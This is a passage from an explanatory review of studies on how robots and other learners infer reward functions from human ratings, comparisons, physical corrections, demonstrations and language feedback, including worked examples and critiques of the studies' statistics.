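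A mismatch can be a contradiction or the result of a tie in the ratings. If someone gives answer A four stars and answer B three but picks B in a direct comparison, the two judgements contradict each other. If they give both answers four stars and then pick B, the measure also counts a mismatch, but they may have noticed a difference too small for the scale to express. Contradictions are worse for a learner because they point it towards the wrong answer, while ties only leave out information. A mismatch also can't show which judgement is closer to what the person wants, because there is no assigned reward to check it against.

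### When is a richer answer worth it?

Ratings can be less consistent than choices and still teach as much if people give them faster. If people's choices are right 90% of the time, the information formula from the section on ease gives 4.6 bits a minute at the 8.7 choices a minute that White and colleagues recorded. Two-level ratings at 14.0 a minute would teach as much if they were right about 82% of the time. Ratings are therefore a good option when people can judge a single attempt fairly reliably, particularly when attempts take a long time to watch.

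Whether people can do this probably depends on whether they know what good behaviour looks like. White and colleagues showed participants examples of desired and undesired behaviour before they began. Pepper's teachers hadn't seen a successful movement, which may explain why some of them gave five stars to near misses at first and only to catches later. Choices between two attempts are safer when the robot is learning something new and its best attempt keeps improving, because raising your standards doesn't change which attempt is better. Sliders between two trajectories keep part of this advantage, since answering more or less boldly changes the size of the preference but not its direction.

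Choosing between two attempts is hard when they are nearly alike, as some of Pepper's teachers complained, and it also takes longer, as in the cheetah task. With ratings, teachers can avoid this difficulty by giving both attempts the same score, but then the robot can't learn which is better. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings to separate good behaviour from bad and then using choices to refine it, but they leave that combination to future work.

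## When do physical corrections work?

People can teach a robot arm by pushing it, as long as its reward function already includes the features that matter and only their weights are wrong. In an experiment with ten people, a robot that learned from pushes did its tasks better than one that only gave way to them, and people had to push it less. Few user studies test whether pushes teach a reward better than demonstrations or comparisons do.

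### How a push changes the weights

To learn from a push, the robot first has to guess which trajectory the person wanted. Losey and colleagues describe a procedure that the robot repeats at every time step:

1. The robot plans the trajectory that scores highest under its current weights, and follows it. The arm behaves like a spring, so a person can push it off course but feels some resistance.
2. When the person pushes, the robot bends the planned trajectory in the direction of the push. It takes the result to be the trajectory the person intended.
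3. The robot applies the update rule from the first section, shifting each weight by α times the difference between the feature scores of the intended and planned trajectories. Then it plans again.

The resistance in the first step lets the person feel where the arm is heading and whether it needs another push.

The formula for the second step is

intended trajectory = planned trajectory + μ × A⁻¹ × push

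The number μ sets the size of the bend, and the matrix A determines how the bend spreads along the path. Suppose the plan has five evenly spaced points, and a push moves the middle one down 20 cm. With the matrix that Losey and colleagues used, the points on either side move down 10 cm and the endpoints don't move. In their original experiment, Bajcsy and colleagues used a matrix based on acceleration, which gives a smoother curve.

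To see how an accidental change affects the weights, suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table. Its two features are closeness to the table and how upright the cup is, and the person's true weights are 1 for each. The arm can take three paths:

| Path | Closeness to table | Uprightness | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, cup upright | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Low, cup nearly upright | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
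| Very low, cup tilted | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The robot starts with weights of 0 for closeness and 1 for uprightness, so it takes the high path. The person pushes the arm down and accidentally tilts the cup. The bent trajectory scores 0.7 for closeness and 0.6 for uprightness, which is a change of +0.5 and −0.4. With α = 2, the new weights are

closeness: 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.0

uprightness: 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2

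The closeness weight is now exactly right, but the robot has also learned that tilting hardly matters. It takes the very low path and tilts the cup, so the person has to correct it again. With α = 1, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.6, and the robot would take the low path that the person wants. A smaller α limits how far a clumsy push can throw off the weights, but, as in the earlier laptop example, the person may also have to push again.

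Losey and colleagues derive the rule from a version of the noisy-choice model. They assume that people are more likely to intend a trajectory if it has a high reward and stays close to the robot's plan, since larger changes take more effort. The robot then looks for weights that explain the pushes well and stay close to its initial weights. The effort term drops out because it does not depend on the weights. In the derivation, α is the variance of the robot's initial beliefs, so a designer who trusts the initial weights should choose a small α.

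The robot could also follow the bent trajectory without updating its weights. In a simulated version of the laptop task, a robot that did this changed its path only locally with each correction, while a robot that updated its weights kept clear of the laptop after four corrections.

### Learning from pushes or giving way to them

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. Everyone worked with two robots, and the researchers varied which came first. One robot learned from pushes. The other gave way when pushed and returned to its original path as soon as the person let go, which is how robot arms usually respond to contact.

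The robots had three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. In each task, the robot began with the wrong weight for the feature that mattered. The researchers showed participants the robot's initial path and the desired one, and asked them to achieve the desired path with as little pushing as possible. Participants tried each task twice with each robot.

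The learning robot required less force and less time in contact with the person, and it came closer to the desired behaviour (p < 0.0001 for all three). The survey used scales from 1 to 7, where higher scores are better:

| | Robot that gave way | Robot that learned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | below 0.0001 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 | below 0.0001 |
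| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 | below 0.0001 |
| Responded predictably | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |

Some of these differences were almost inevitable, because one of the statements about understanding was "The robot learned from my corrections", and the robot that gave way could not learn. Predictability, however, did not improve. One participant felt that a hard enough push sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode", so people could see that the robot had changed its behaviour without understanding why.

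As in the tile study, the p-values for force, time and behaviour are probably too small, because the tests appear to treat all 120 attempts as independent. The survey tests do not have this problem, and their differences are large enough to make the overall result believable.

The experiment was easy for the robot. Participants had just seen the path they were meant to produce, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. The robot also had only one weight to learn in each task, so it could not learn the wrong thing about another feature from a push, which is what happened with the tilted cup in the example.

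### When a push changes too much

*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and two colleagues, 2018) addresses accidental changes by assuming that each push is about a single feature. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only its weight. In the coffee example, closeness changed by 0.5 and uprightness by 0.4, so the robot updates only the closeness weight. Both weights are then 1, and the robot takes the right path. Losey and colleagues give a fuller account of this approach.

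The rule fails if the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had changed closeness by 0.3 and uprightness by −0.4, the robot would have learned that tilting matters less and learned nothing about height.

Simulated people who corrected the robot perfectly did equally well whether it updated every weight or one at a time. Those who tended to pull the arm towards their own body by accident had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average if it updated every weight, and 3.56 if it updated one at a time.

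The researchers then had 12 people try both rules on a real robot arm, in varied order. In one task the robot carried the cup too high. In the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so participants had to correct two features. They knew which rule the robot was using, but nobody told them to correct one feature at a time.

| Updating one weight at a time, compared with all at once | One feature wrong | Two features wrong |
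|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Final cup angle | Better | Better |
| Final height above the table | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

The robot's height was worse in the simpler task, which is surprising because it had only one thing to learn there. Losey and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps the push changed the angle more than the height at some moments, so the robot updated the angle's weight instead of the height's.

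Participants thought that the one-at-a-time robot interpreted their corrections better (p = 0.03) and that they had to undo fewer mistakes with it (p < 0.01). But they did not rate their teaching as significantly more successful, and the rule did not significantly change how hard or how long they pushed. With 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction in effort.

Updating one weight at a time does not help if the robot has no feature for what the person is correcting. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup, and someone pushes its arm sideways, away from a vase, which also lowers the arm slightly. If the robot only has features for height and tilt, it will conclude that the person wants the cup lower. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, suggests checking whether the push would be a sensible way to achieve any of the goals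 the robot can represent. A sideways push is a poor way to lower a cup, so the robot should learn little from it. They report that this reduced unintended learning when people corrected a real arm.

A push can also be hard to interpret without the one that follows it. Someone might push the robot's arm away from a laptop, see that it is now too close to their face, and push it up. A robot that interprets the first push alone will infer that the person wanted the arm closer to their face. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes a method that learns from the whole series of pushes instead of treating each one separately.

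### When people step in

If people physically correct every mistake a robot makes, the robot can treat the absence of a correction as approval. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how far the assumption that people correct every mistake holds, and whether it depends on the robot's behaviour.

Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and guided it by hand when they thought it necessary. For half of them the robot was competent and would have placed 75% of the shapes correctly without help. For the other half it would have placed only 25% correctly. The robot moved in one of three ways: directly to its target, in an exaggerated curve that made the target obvious early on ("legible" motion), or towards other holes first. Ten people saw each combination of competence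 and motion. Participants believed that the robot was learning and that its success would raise their pay, but the researchers had fixed its movements in advance and paid everyone the maximum.

The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot, and so to correct it later and miss more of its failures. They report the opposite. When the motion was direct or legible, people corrected the competent robot about a second earlier. The paper also gives these error rates:

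| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were failures | 7.1% | 4.1% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

However, the last row does not fit the other two. The competent robot would have failed 16 times and succeeded 48 times. According to the first two rows, people left about 0.4 of those failures and 43 of those successes uncorrected, so failures should make up 1% of the uncorrected attempts, not the reported 7.1%. The same calculation for the incompetent robot gives 26%, not the reported 4.1%. If the column labels are swapped, the expected figures become 3.7% for the competent robot and 8.5% for the incompetent one, close to the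 4.1% and 7.1% the table would then report. The paper may have mixed up its two groups. If the mix-up also affected the timing results, the experiment supports what the researchers originally expected. Only the raw data could settle this, and until then it would be unwise to design a robot around either conclusion.

Some of the findings do not depend on the labels. People left some failures uncorrected and corrected some attempts that would have succeeded. They missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.01). Missed failures are worse for learning, because a robot that treats silence as approval will learn that the wrong hole is acceptable, whereas an unnecessary correction still leads it to the right hole. Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement, but with groups of ten, the study could have detected only a large effect.

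The experiment also tested the assumption that people trade precision against effort. Corrections that took more force tended to be more precise, but the relationship was weak in every group. A robot should therefore not infer much from how hard someone pushes.

If people do not step in at random, the moment they choose may itself be informative. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people in earlier research. The method turns each correction into a set of comparisons. The corrected path counts as better than the rest of the path the robot had planned. In one version, among the moments before the correction, earlier ones also count as better than later ones, on the assumption that the person grew steadily less satisfied until they stepped in. Another version uses the assumption that satisfaction rises to a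 peak and then falls.

What people did after stepping in was particularly useful for inferring their goal, and the robot's movements beforehand were useful for predicting corrections. A model that used both did well at both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in its training data. Wang and colleagues advise giving less weight to what a robot did before a correction, particularly if the robot is incompetent. These results partly answer that warning, since the earlier movements may be less informative about the goal but still help a robot predict when someone will object.

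### Moving the arm or picking a better path

People can improve a robot's plan without touching the robot. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) built a system that lets people give feedback in two ways. The robot shows its planned trajectories in a simulator, ranked by their current scores, and the person can tap a lower-ranked trajectory that is better than the top one, which amounts to a comparison. Or they can put the arm into a mode where it feels almost weightless and move one point of the path by hand. The researchers also built an on-screen version for a robot whose arm lacked this mode.

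Jain and colleagues recommend moving the arm when training has just begun, when every trajectory on the list is bad, and when the best one needs only a small repair. In the first two cases, the list may have nothing good to choose, and in the third, a person can fix the error directly instead of hoping for a better version. Tapping a trajectory makes more sense when a good one is already on the list.

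Both types of feedback update the weights by the same rule as pushes do. The person never has to produce the best trajectory. If each piece of feedback closes, on average, a fraction f of the gap between the robot's reward and the best possible reward, then after T pieces the average regret is at most proportional to

1 / (f × √T)

plus a term for feedback that falls short of this standard. In the original cup task, the straight path has a reward of 2 and the best path a reward of 3. Someone who moves the arm to the wide detour, with a reward of 2.8, closes 80% of the gap. If people's corrections closed only 40%, the robot would need four times as many to get the same guarantee.

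A robot should treat a correction as an improvement, not as a perfect demonstration. Jain and colleagues compared their method, which does this, with one that treats corrections as perfect demonstrations. They tested both on trajectories that experts had rated for household and grocery-checkout tasks. The other method ranked the trajectories much less accurately because it accumulated contradictory examples.

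A single rule for both types would make a fair test possible. One group could teach only by moving the arm and another only by tapping, for the same number of minutes, and the researchers could then measure regret on new tasks. Studies of this kind are scarce. The experiments by Bajcsy and colleagues and Losey and colleagues compared ways of responding to pushes, so they show that corrections can teach a reward, but not that they teach it better than another feedback type would have. Among the studies described earlier, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences* compared whole systems, and participants in the experiment by Koppol and colleagues made no corrections. Kreutzer and colleagues compared corrections directly with another type, but their participants made corrections by rewriting translations, which is very different from pushing an arm.

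In Larian and colleagues' analysis of computed feedback, five corrections left more candidate reward functions than five demonstrations or five comparisons. With unlimited feedback, corrections did better than demonstrations but worse than comparisons. The two paths in a correction always start from the same place, so corrections cover a narrower range of paths than comparisons do. But the analysis counts every piece of feedback equally. A real push takes a few seconds, and the person gives it while the robot is working, so corrections could still teach more per minute of a person's attention.

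## When does telling teach more than showing?

A sentence can name the feature the teacher has in mind, whereas a robot has to infer it from a push or a demonstration. In experiments where people taught each other, words conveyed complicated rules better than examples did if the teacher could see the features the rule depended on. When those features were hidden from the teacher, examples worked better. Artificial learners can learn a reward from ordinary comments, but the main experiment on this did not compare comments with demonstrations.

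### Teaching a rule to another person

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, paired up online participants to play a game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a character around the screen and collect objects worth +1 or −1 point. There were eight kinds of object, each blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Both players could see the objects, but only the other player, the teacher, could see what they were worth.

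After each attempt, some teachers sent the learner chat messages, and others replayed the same level while the learner watched. Each pair used one method for all ten rounds, and each round had a new layout. At the end, the learner had to say what each of the eight kinds was worth.

The researchers also varied the rule that separated good objects from bad ones. They measured its difficulty by Boolean complexity, a score from earlier research that roughly counts how often a short statement of the rule mentions a feature. The count is not exact for the last rule in the table, which can be shortened to "hollow pink shapes and solid squares" and so mentions features four times, not six. They recruited 480 people, and 208 pairs finished all ten rounds.

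| Boolean complexity | Example of a rule for good objects | Odds of a correct answer, language relative to demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pink shapes | 1.2 times as high |
| 4 | Solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes | 2.3 times as high |
| 6 | Pink shapes except solid triangles, plus solid blue squares | 3.6 times as high |

The last column follows from the paper's regression. Its coefficient was 0.38 for language (p < 0.0001) and 0.11 for the interaction between language and complexity (p < 0.001). The researchers coded language as 1 and demonstration as −1 and measured complexity from its average of 3.67, so the ratio of the odds is

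exp(2 × (0.38 + 0.11 × (complexity − 3.67)))

The teaching method made little difference for the simplest rule. As the rule became more complicated, learners did worse with both methods, but their results fell faster with demonstrations.

The second p-value may be too low because, as in the tile study, the test appears to treat each person's answers as independent. By a rough calculation, the overall advantage of language would remain significant even if each learner's eight answers were perfectly correlated, but the growth of that advantage with complexity would not be significant if the correlation were about 0.4. Learners' game scores followed a similar pattern, however, which makes the result more believable.

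People who learned from demonstrations tended to infer a rule that was too simple (p = 0.045, a weak effect). Someone who sees the teacher pick up mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is. Some teachers may also have simplified the rule on purpose, since an approximate rule earns the learner a decent score.

### Hiding the features from the teacher

Sumers and colleagues suspected that language did better because it can refer to features such as "pink" directly, while a demonstration can only involve particular objects. They tested this with the two simpler rules in a second experiment, which 284 pairs completed. Some teachers saw the same display as before. Others saw where each object was and whether it was good or bad, but not its colour, shape or fill. The learner's display did not change.

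Hiding the features from teachers made teaching by language much less effective but had little effect on teaching by demonstration (p < 0.001 for the interaction). If the coding was the same as in the first experiment, the odds ratio in favour of language was about four times as high when teachers could see the features as when they could not. This difference would be significant even if each learner's eight answers were perfectly correlated.

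With the simplest rule, learners in every group ended up knowing which objects were good. But pairs who used language without the features scored lower over the ten rounds than pairs who used demonstrations, so they must have taken longer to learn this.

The researchers preregistered the sample size and analyses for both experiments. They simplified the analysis of the scores in the second experiment and reported the change.

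The messages show what went wrong. Teachers who could see the features wrote about colours, shapes and fill, and those statements stayed true in the next layout. Teachers who could not see them wrote about positions, as in "top left the top 2 are negative". To use that message in the next round, the learner has to remember what those two objects looked like and guess which of their features made them bad. One teacher did give the value of every object in every round, so teachers could still put the information into words, but few people would go to that much trouble.

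A teacher who gives a demonstration doesn't need to know what the learner sees. The teacher picks up the good objects, and the learner sees that they are solid and pink and infers that solid, pink objects are good.

An earlier version of the game led to the same conclusion. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had 164 pairs play with objects worth between −10 and 10 points. These are the learners' average total scores:

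| | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also scored 59, so messages from teachers who could not see the features did not help on average. When teachers could see everything, chat and demonstrations led to almost the same score, but learners learned different things. Those who watched demonstrations tended to favour circles of any colour, whereas those who read messages gave more weight to the combination of colour and shape that was worth most.

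In the 2023 experiment, participants also rated how difficult the game was. With the intermediate rule, people who taught by demonstration found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. With language, both teachers and learners found it easy when the teacher could see the features and hard when the teacher could not. Koppol and colleagues reported that people find demonstrating easy, but these ratings suggest it may be easy for the teacher because it leaves the hard part to the learner.

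### What carries over to machines

The learners in these experiments were people who shared a language with their teachers. They already knew what "pink" and "hollow" meant, and could cope with misspellings and vague remarks. A robot needs software that connects each word to something it can measure. If it represents the world only as unnamed numbers, its teacher is in much the same situation as the teachers who could see positions but not colours.

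Demonstrating in the game also differed from demonstrating with a robot arm. Teachers used simple controls to steer a character and give examples of a concept, and 75% of the demonstrations in the second experiment earned the highest possible score. In the robot study by Palan and colleagues, people struggled to steer a seven-jointed arm from a keyboard. Demonstrations in the game therefore avoided the errors that spoil them in robotics. The game also couldn't test how well demonstrations teach a movement, which is the main reason for giving them.

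A machine might have learned more from the same demonstrations than people did. Half of the eight kinds of object were good, and teachers mostly picked up good ones. A program that listed everything the teacher collected would probably have recorded all four good kinds within a few rounds, however complicated the rule. People have to watch a moving character, remember what it touched and think of a rule, all at once. Some of the advantage of language may therefore come from the limits of human memory and attention. But a list would not work for a robot arm, which could follow countless paths that differ in many features at once.

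Better demonstrations might also have narrowed the gap. Most teachers in the game just played as well as they could. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in *Showing versus Doing* that people behave differently when they try to be informative. Their participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles, and one group had to show which colours were safe while the other just did the task. The group that had to show visited a greater variety of safe colours and more often went back over tiles. A robot that assumes people are only trying to earn the highest reward could wrongly infer that they prefer to retrace their steps.

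Some evidence suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on sharing a human language. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports simulations in which pairs of artificial agents developed their own ways to communicate. Agents that used demonstrations did better on easy tasks, and agents that used language improved as the tasks became harder.

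### Turning comments into a reward

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), the learner was a machine. The researchers first recorded 1,040 rounds of messages from 104 pairs of people playing a similar game with nine kinds of object, in three colours and three shapes. Teachers could write whatever they liked. They praised or criticised what the learner had just done in 63% of rounds, described which features were good or bad in 34%, and said what the learner should have done instead in 6%. Some rounds contained more than one kind of comment. Teachers mostly began with descriptions and moved on to praise as the learner improved.

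To learn from a comment, the machine needs to know how positive it is and what it is about. Standard software for analysing social media posts supplied the first, as a number called the sentiment. The second depends on the kind of comment:

| Comment | What it is taken to be about | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | The objects the learner has just collected | +17 |
| "Top left would have been better" | The objects in that corner | +17 |
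| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | Light-blue squares | +13 |

The machine then looks for reward weights that explain the sentiments. It assumes that

sentiment = sum of (share of each kind of object × its weight) + random error

Praise has the same weakness as a demonstration, because the learner has to guess which feature the praise is for. Suppose the learner has just collected two pink squares and two blue circles, so each kind has a share of one half, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent". With the settings in the paper, both weights rise from 0 to about 16, even if the teacher was pleased only about the squares. If the teacher writes instead that pink squares are high valued, with a sentiment of 13, the weight for pink squares rises to about 13 and that for blue circles stays at 0. These weights exceed the true maximum of 10 points, but only their relative sizes affect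 which objects the learner collects.

The researchers built three learners:

- The **literal** learner uses only the rule above.
- The **pragmatic** learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. If someone writes just "pink circles", it assumes that they mean pink circles are good. It also lowers the weights of everything the comment did not mention, on the assumption that people mention what matters.
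- The third learner is a small **neural network**, trained on the recorded games to predict the teacher's reward from the words and the objects collected. Nobody told it about sentiment or the three kinds of comment.

Another 148 people then each taught one of these learners live. The score below is the percentage of the highest possible score, averaged over all ten rounds, including the early ones when the learner had learned almost nothing.

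| Learner | Average score with live teachers |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human, from the first experiment | 44.3% |

The pragmatic learner did better than the literal one by an estimated 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). This estimate also uses games in which the learners received the recorded messages. A learner that can interpret what people leave unsaid therefore does a good deal better. The human learners had an advantage because only they saw their score after each round.

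The researchers also trained the learners on one kind of recorded comment at a time and tested them on 100 new layouts. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with praise and criticism, and 31.7% with statements about what it should have done. This fits the explanation in *Show or tell?* that language works well when it names features. But the game suited that kind of language because its colours and shapes were easy to name, and the researchers had listed the synonyms in advance for two of the three learners. The neural network mishandled descriptions of bad features, which were rare in its training data.

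This experiment shows that people can teach a machine a reward with ordinary comments. It doesn't show that comments work better than demonstrations, because no group taught by demonstration.

### Using a sentence to explain a demonstration

More recent work combines language with demonstrations. Suppose someone guides a robot arm in a wide curve that avoids a laptop but passes close to a person. The robot can't tell from the movement whether the laptop matters, the distance to the person matters, or both. Adding "Stay away from the laptop" resolves the ambiguity, and the demonstration shows what counts as "away".

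Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, gave the instruction to a large language model, together with a description of the 19 numbers that record the positions of the arm, laptop, table and person and the arm's rotation. The language model marks which numbers matter. While the robot learns a reward from the demonstrations, the method makes random changes to the numbers that don't matter and penalises any effect on the reward:

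total error = failure to explain the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

The constant λ sets how strictly the robot must ignore the numbers that the language model marks as irrelevant. Deleting those numbers would be simpler, but it worked badly because the model sometimes marked useful ones.

A demonstration can also clarify an ambiguous instruction. If someone says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one and infers what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right interpretation 76% of the time.

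In simulation, an earlier method that used the same sentences without marking the relevant numbers needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the new method. On a real arm, the new method's regret was 45% lower. But none of the data come from ordinary participants. The researchers computed the simulated demonstrations and generated the instructions automatically, and two experts gave all 1,200 demonstrations on the real arm. Real teachers may give vaguer instructions, or demonstrate one thing and say another.

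FLEX, a method described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), uses sentences from real participants. It chooses the reward's features from language and learns their weights from demonstrations. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen it to cover all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature for a bowl.

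Twelve people each used FLEX and two other methods, one that could only add features and one that could only remove them from a long list. For each method, they watched a simulated arm, compared its path with the one they were supposed to teach, and typed five corrections in a row. They thought FLEX understood their intentions better than either of the other methods (p = 0.006 and p = 0.031), but they didn't find it significantly easier to use. When the researchers later combined these corrections with demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX had learned the assigned reward by the end of each series.

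Experts had given the demonstrations, so the participants supplied only the words. Because all three methods used language, the experiment shows that interpreting corrections flexibly helps, but it does not measure how much the corrections added to the demonstrations.

*CIVIL* (2025) comes closer to testing that. Ten students taught a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, in two rounds of five minutes each. In one round they only gave demonstrations. In the other they also attached small markers to important objects and said aloud what mattered, which left less time for demonstrating. The robot did significantly better after the second kind of teaching, so explaining was a better use of those minutes than more demonstrations. But the study can't separate the effect of words from that of markers, and the learning algorithm differed between the rounds. Another limitation is that the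 robot learned to copy actions instead of learning a reward.

### When showing should still win

Naming a feature doesn't convey how much it matters. "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" contains some information about the weight, but FLEX doesn't use it and learns the weights from demonstrations instead. In the cup task from the first section, the person would have to say that distance from the laptop matters one and a half times as much as speed. Moving the cup along the narrow detour is easier, although a single demonstration only narrows down the ratio.

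Some movements are also hard to describe, such as the flick of the wrist that turns a pancake. Sumers and colleagues mention that teachers of music, dance, sport, martial arts and surgery often demonstrate, even though these fields have large specialised vocabularies. The fact that teachers choose to demonstrate doesn't prove that they are right to do so.

Memory research gives more direct support. *Action-Based Encoding Improves Instruction Following in Children and Adolescents* reviews experiments in which both children and adults remembered more of a series of actions after watching a silent video of them than after hearing spoken instructions. *Exploring the effects of demonstration and enactment in facilitating recall of instructions in working memory* describes the same advantage in adults. But these experiments tested whether people could recall the steps, not whether they understood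 what the steps were for. A robot can store spoken steps without forgetting any, so demonstrations would not help it in the same way.

Telling can teach more than showing even when the skill is physical. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity for Cumulative Culture*, people who learned to make stone tools produced better ones after verbal teaching than after imitating someone or learning from a teacher who only gestured. A possible reason, which Sumers and colleagues cite from other research on toolmaking, is that words helped to convey specific ideas such as the "percussion platform", the surface that the toolmaker strikes. A learner may not notice that surface just by watching, but a teacher can point it out in a sentence. The force and angle of the blow are harder to put into words, so a robot learning the same skill would probably need to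 be shown them.

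## Does language feedback teach more than choosing or labelling options?

Language often taught more than choosing or labelling options in the few experiments that compared them, but each experiment gave language some advantage. Ten people rated a kitchen robot higher after teaching it with 20 sentences than with 20 comparisons, but the researchers had already trained it on the kinds of sentence that people would use. In a larger experiment, a language model predicted people's taste in articles better from their answers to its questions than from their labels on examples. A simulated household robot behaved slightly better after a single instruction than after 50 ordinary comparisons, but worse than after 25 comparisons between groups of two.

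### Turning a sentence into a direction

A robot has to link the phrase "move higher" to its movements before it can learn a reward from that feedback. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* represents trajectories and sentences as vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space. Each trajectory is a point and each sentence is a direction, so "move higher" points from lower trajectories towards higher ones.

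To train this space, the researchers collect pairs of trajectories, A and B, each with a sentence that describes how B differs from A. "Move faster" is a correct description if B is faster, even if nobody wants a faster robot. One neural network turns trajectories into vectors, and a language model does the same for sentences. Training adjusts both so that correct sentences get a high probability under the formula

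P(sentence describes the change from A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (b − a)))

The vectors a and b represent trajectories A and B, and s represents the sentence. The product s · (b − a) is positive if s points roughly from a towards b, and negative if it points the other way. In two simulated environments, s pointed the right way in 85% and 83% of the examples held out of training, compared with 50% for guessing.

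When someone comments on a trajectory, the robot adds the sentence's arrow to the trajectory's point, which gives an imaginary trajectory that differs from the real one in the way the person asked for. The robot assumes that the person prefers this imaginary trajectory to the one they watched and to those that other sentences would have produced. It trains its reward function on these assumed preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, as if the person had answered several comparisons.

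Suppose the map in the cup task has only two directions, the distance score and the speed score, and the straight path is at (0, 1). The person says "stay farther from the laptop", which gives the arrow (1, 0) and puts the imaginary path at (1, 1). No real path scores that well on both features, but the robot needs the imaginary path only for comparison. Preferring (1, 1) to (0, 1) shows that the laptop weight is above zero. The person could instead have said "move faster", which would have led to (0, 2), so their choice of sentence also shows that they prefer (1, 1) to (0, 2). This means the ratio of the laptop weight to the speed weight is above 1. When the same person chose the narrow detour over the straight path, the robot learned only that this ratio was above 2/3.

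The second assumption can mislead the robot because people may comment on whatever is most wrong with a trajectory, even if another feature matters more to them. Suppose someone's weights are 0.8 for the laptop and 1 for speed. The narrow detour is still the best path, with a reward of 1.08 against 1 for the straight path, so this person would also ask the robot to stay farther from the laptop. The robot would wrongly conclude that they care more about the laptop than about speed. Their comments on slower paths should correct this mistake.

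### Twenty sentences against twenty comparisons

The researchers tested the method with ten people and a real robot arm, which had to take a spoon off a wall while avoiding a pan on the stove below. Participants could also decide how fast the arm should move. They each typed a comment on 20 trajectories and chose the better trajectory in 20 pairs. Half started with comments, the rest with comparisons. After every five answers, they watched the trajectory that scored highest under the learned reward and rated it from 1 to 5.

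Over the whole session, people rated the trajectories the robot learned from language higher (p < 0.05). In a survey afterwards, language also scored 23.9% higher on average across four questions. All four were about the robot's learning, so the average doesn't measure how easy it was to give the feedback.

The percentage also depends on the scale, which ran from 1 to 5. If comparisons averaged 3, language averaged about 3.7. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 0 to 4, the difference would have been 36%.

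Participants also marked which aspects of each method they found satisfactory:

| Satisfactory aspect | Language | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

People could mark the same aspect for both methods, so their answers may have overlapped. By an exact sign test, the difference in time efficiency is significant regardless of the overlap, but the other two differences are not. We therefore can't conclude that people generally find comparisons more convenient, although that would make sense, since choosing takes one click and commenting requires writing a sentence.

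### Why a sentence took less time

People took 11.3% less time per answer with language than with comparisons, including the time they spent typing. They had to watch two trajectories to make a comparison but only one to write a comment. The researchers add that people spent a long time deciding between trajectories that were almost equally good.

The time language saves therefore depends on how long a trajectory lasts. Suppose it takes ten seconds to watch one trajectory, two seconds to choose between two and nine and a half seconds to type a comment on one. A comparison then takes 22 seconds and a comment 19.5, which is close to the measured saving. If the trajectories last only two seconds, like the longest clips in the experiment by White and colleagues, a comparison takes six seconds and a comment 11.5. Speaking comments instead of typing them would make language feedback faster in both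 cases.

Some of this saving comes from watching only one trajectory. Ratings also require only one, and in White and colleagues' experiment a rating took 38% less time than a choice. The kitchen experiment had no group that rated single trajectories, so it can't separate the benefit of using words from the benefit of watching less.

Nine of ten people called language time-efficient, although it saved only about a ninth of the time per answer. They may have been thinking of how quickly the robot improved, or may have found it tedious to watch 40 trajectories instead of 20. Time per answer varied more with language because some people wrote long sentences. The papers report no significance test for the difference in time.

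### How much help did language get?

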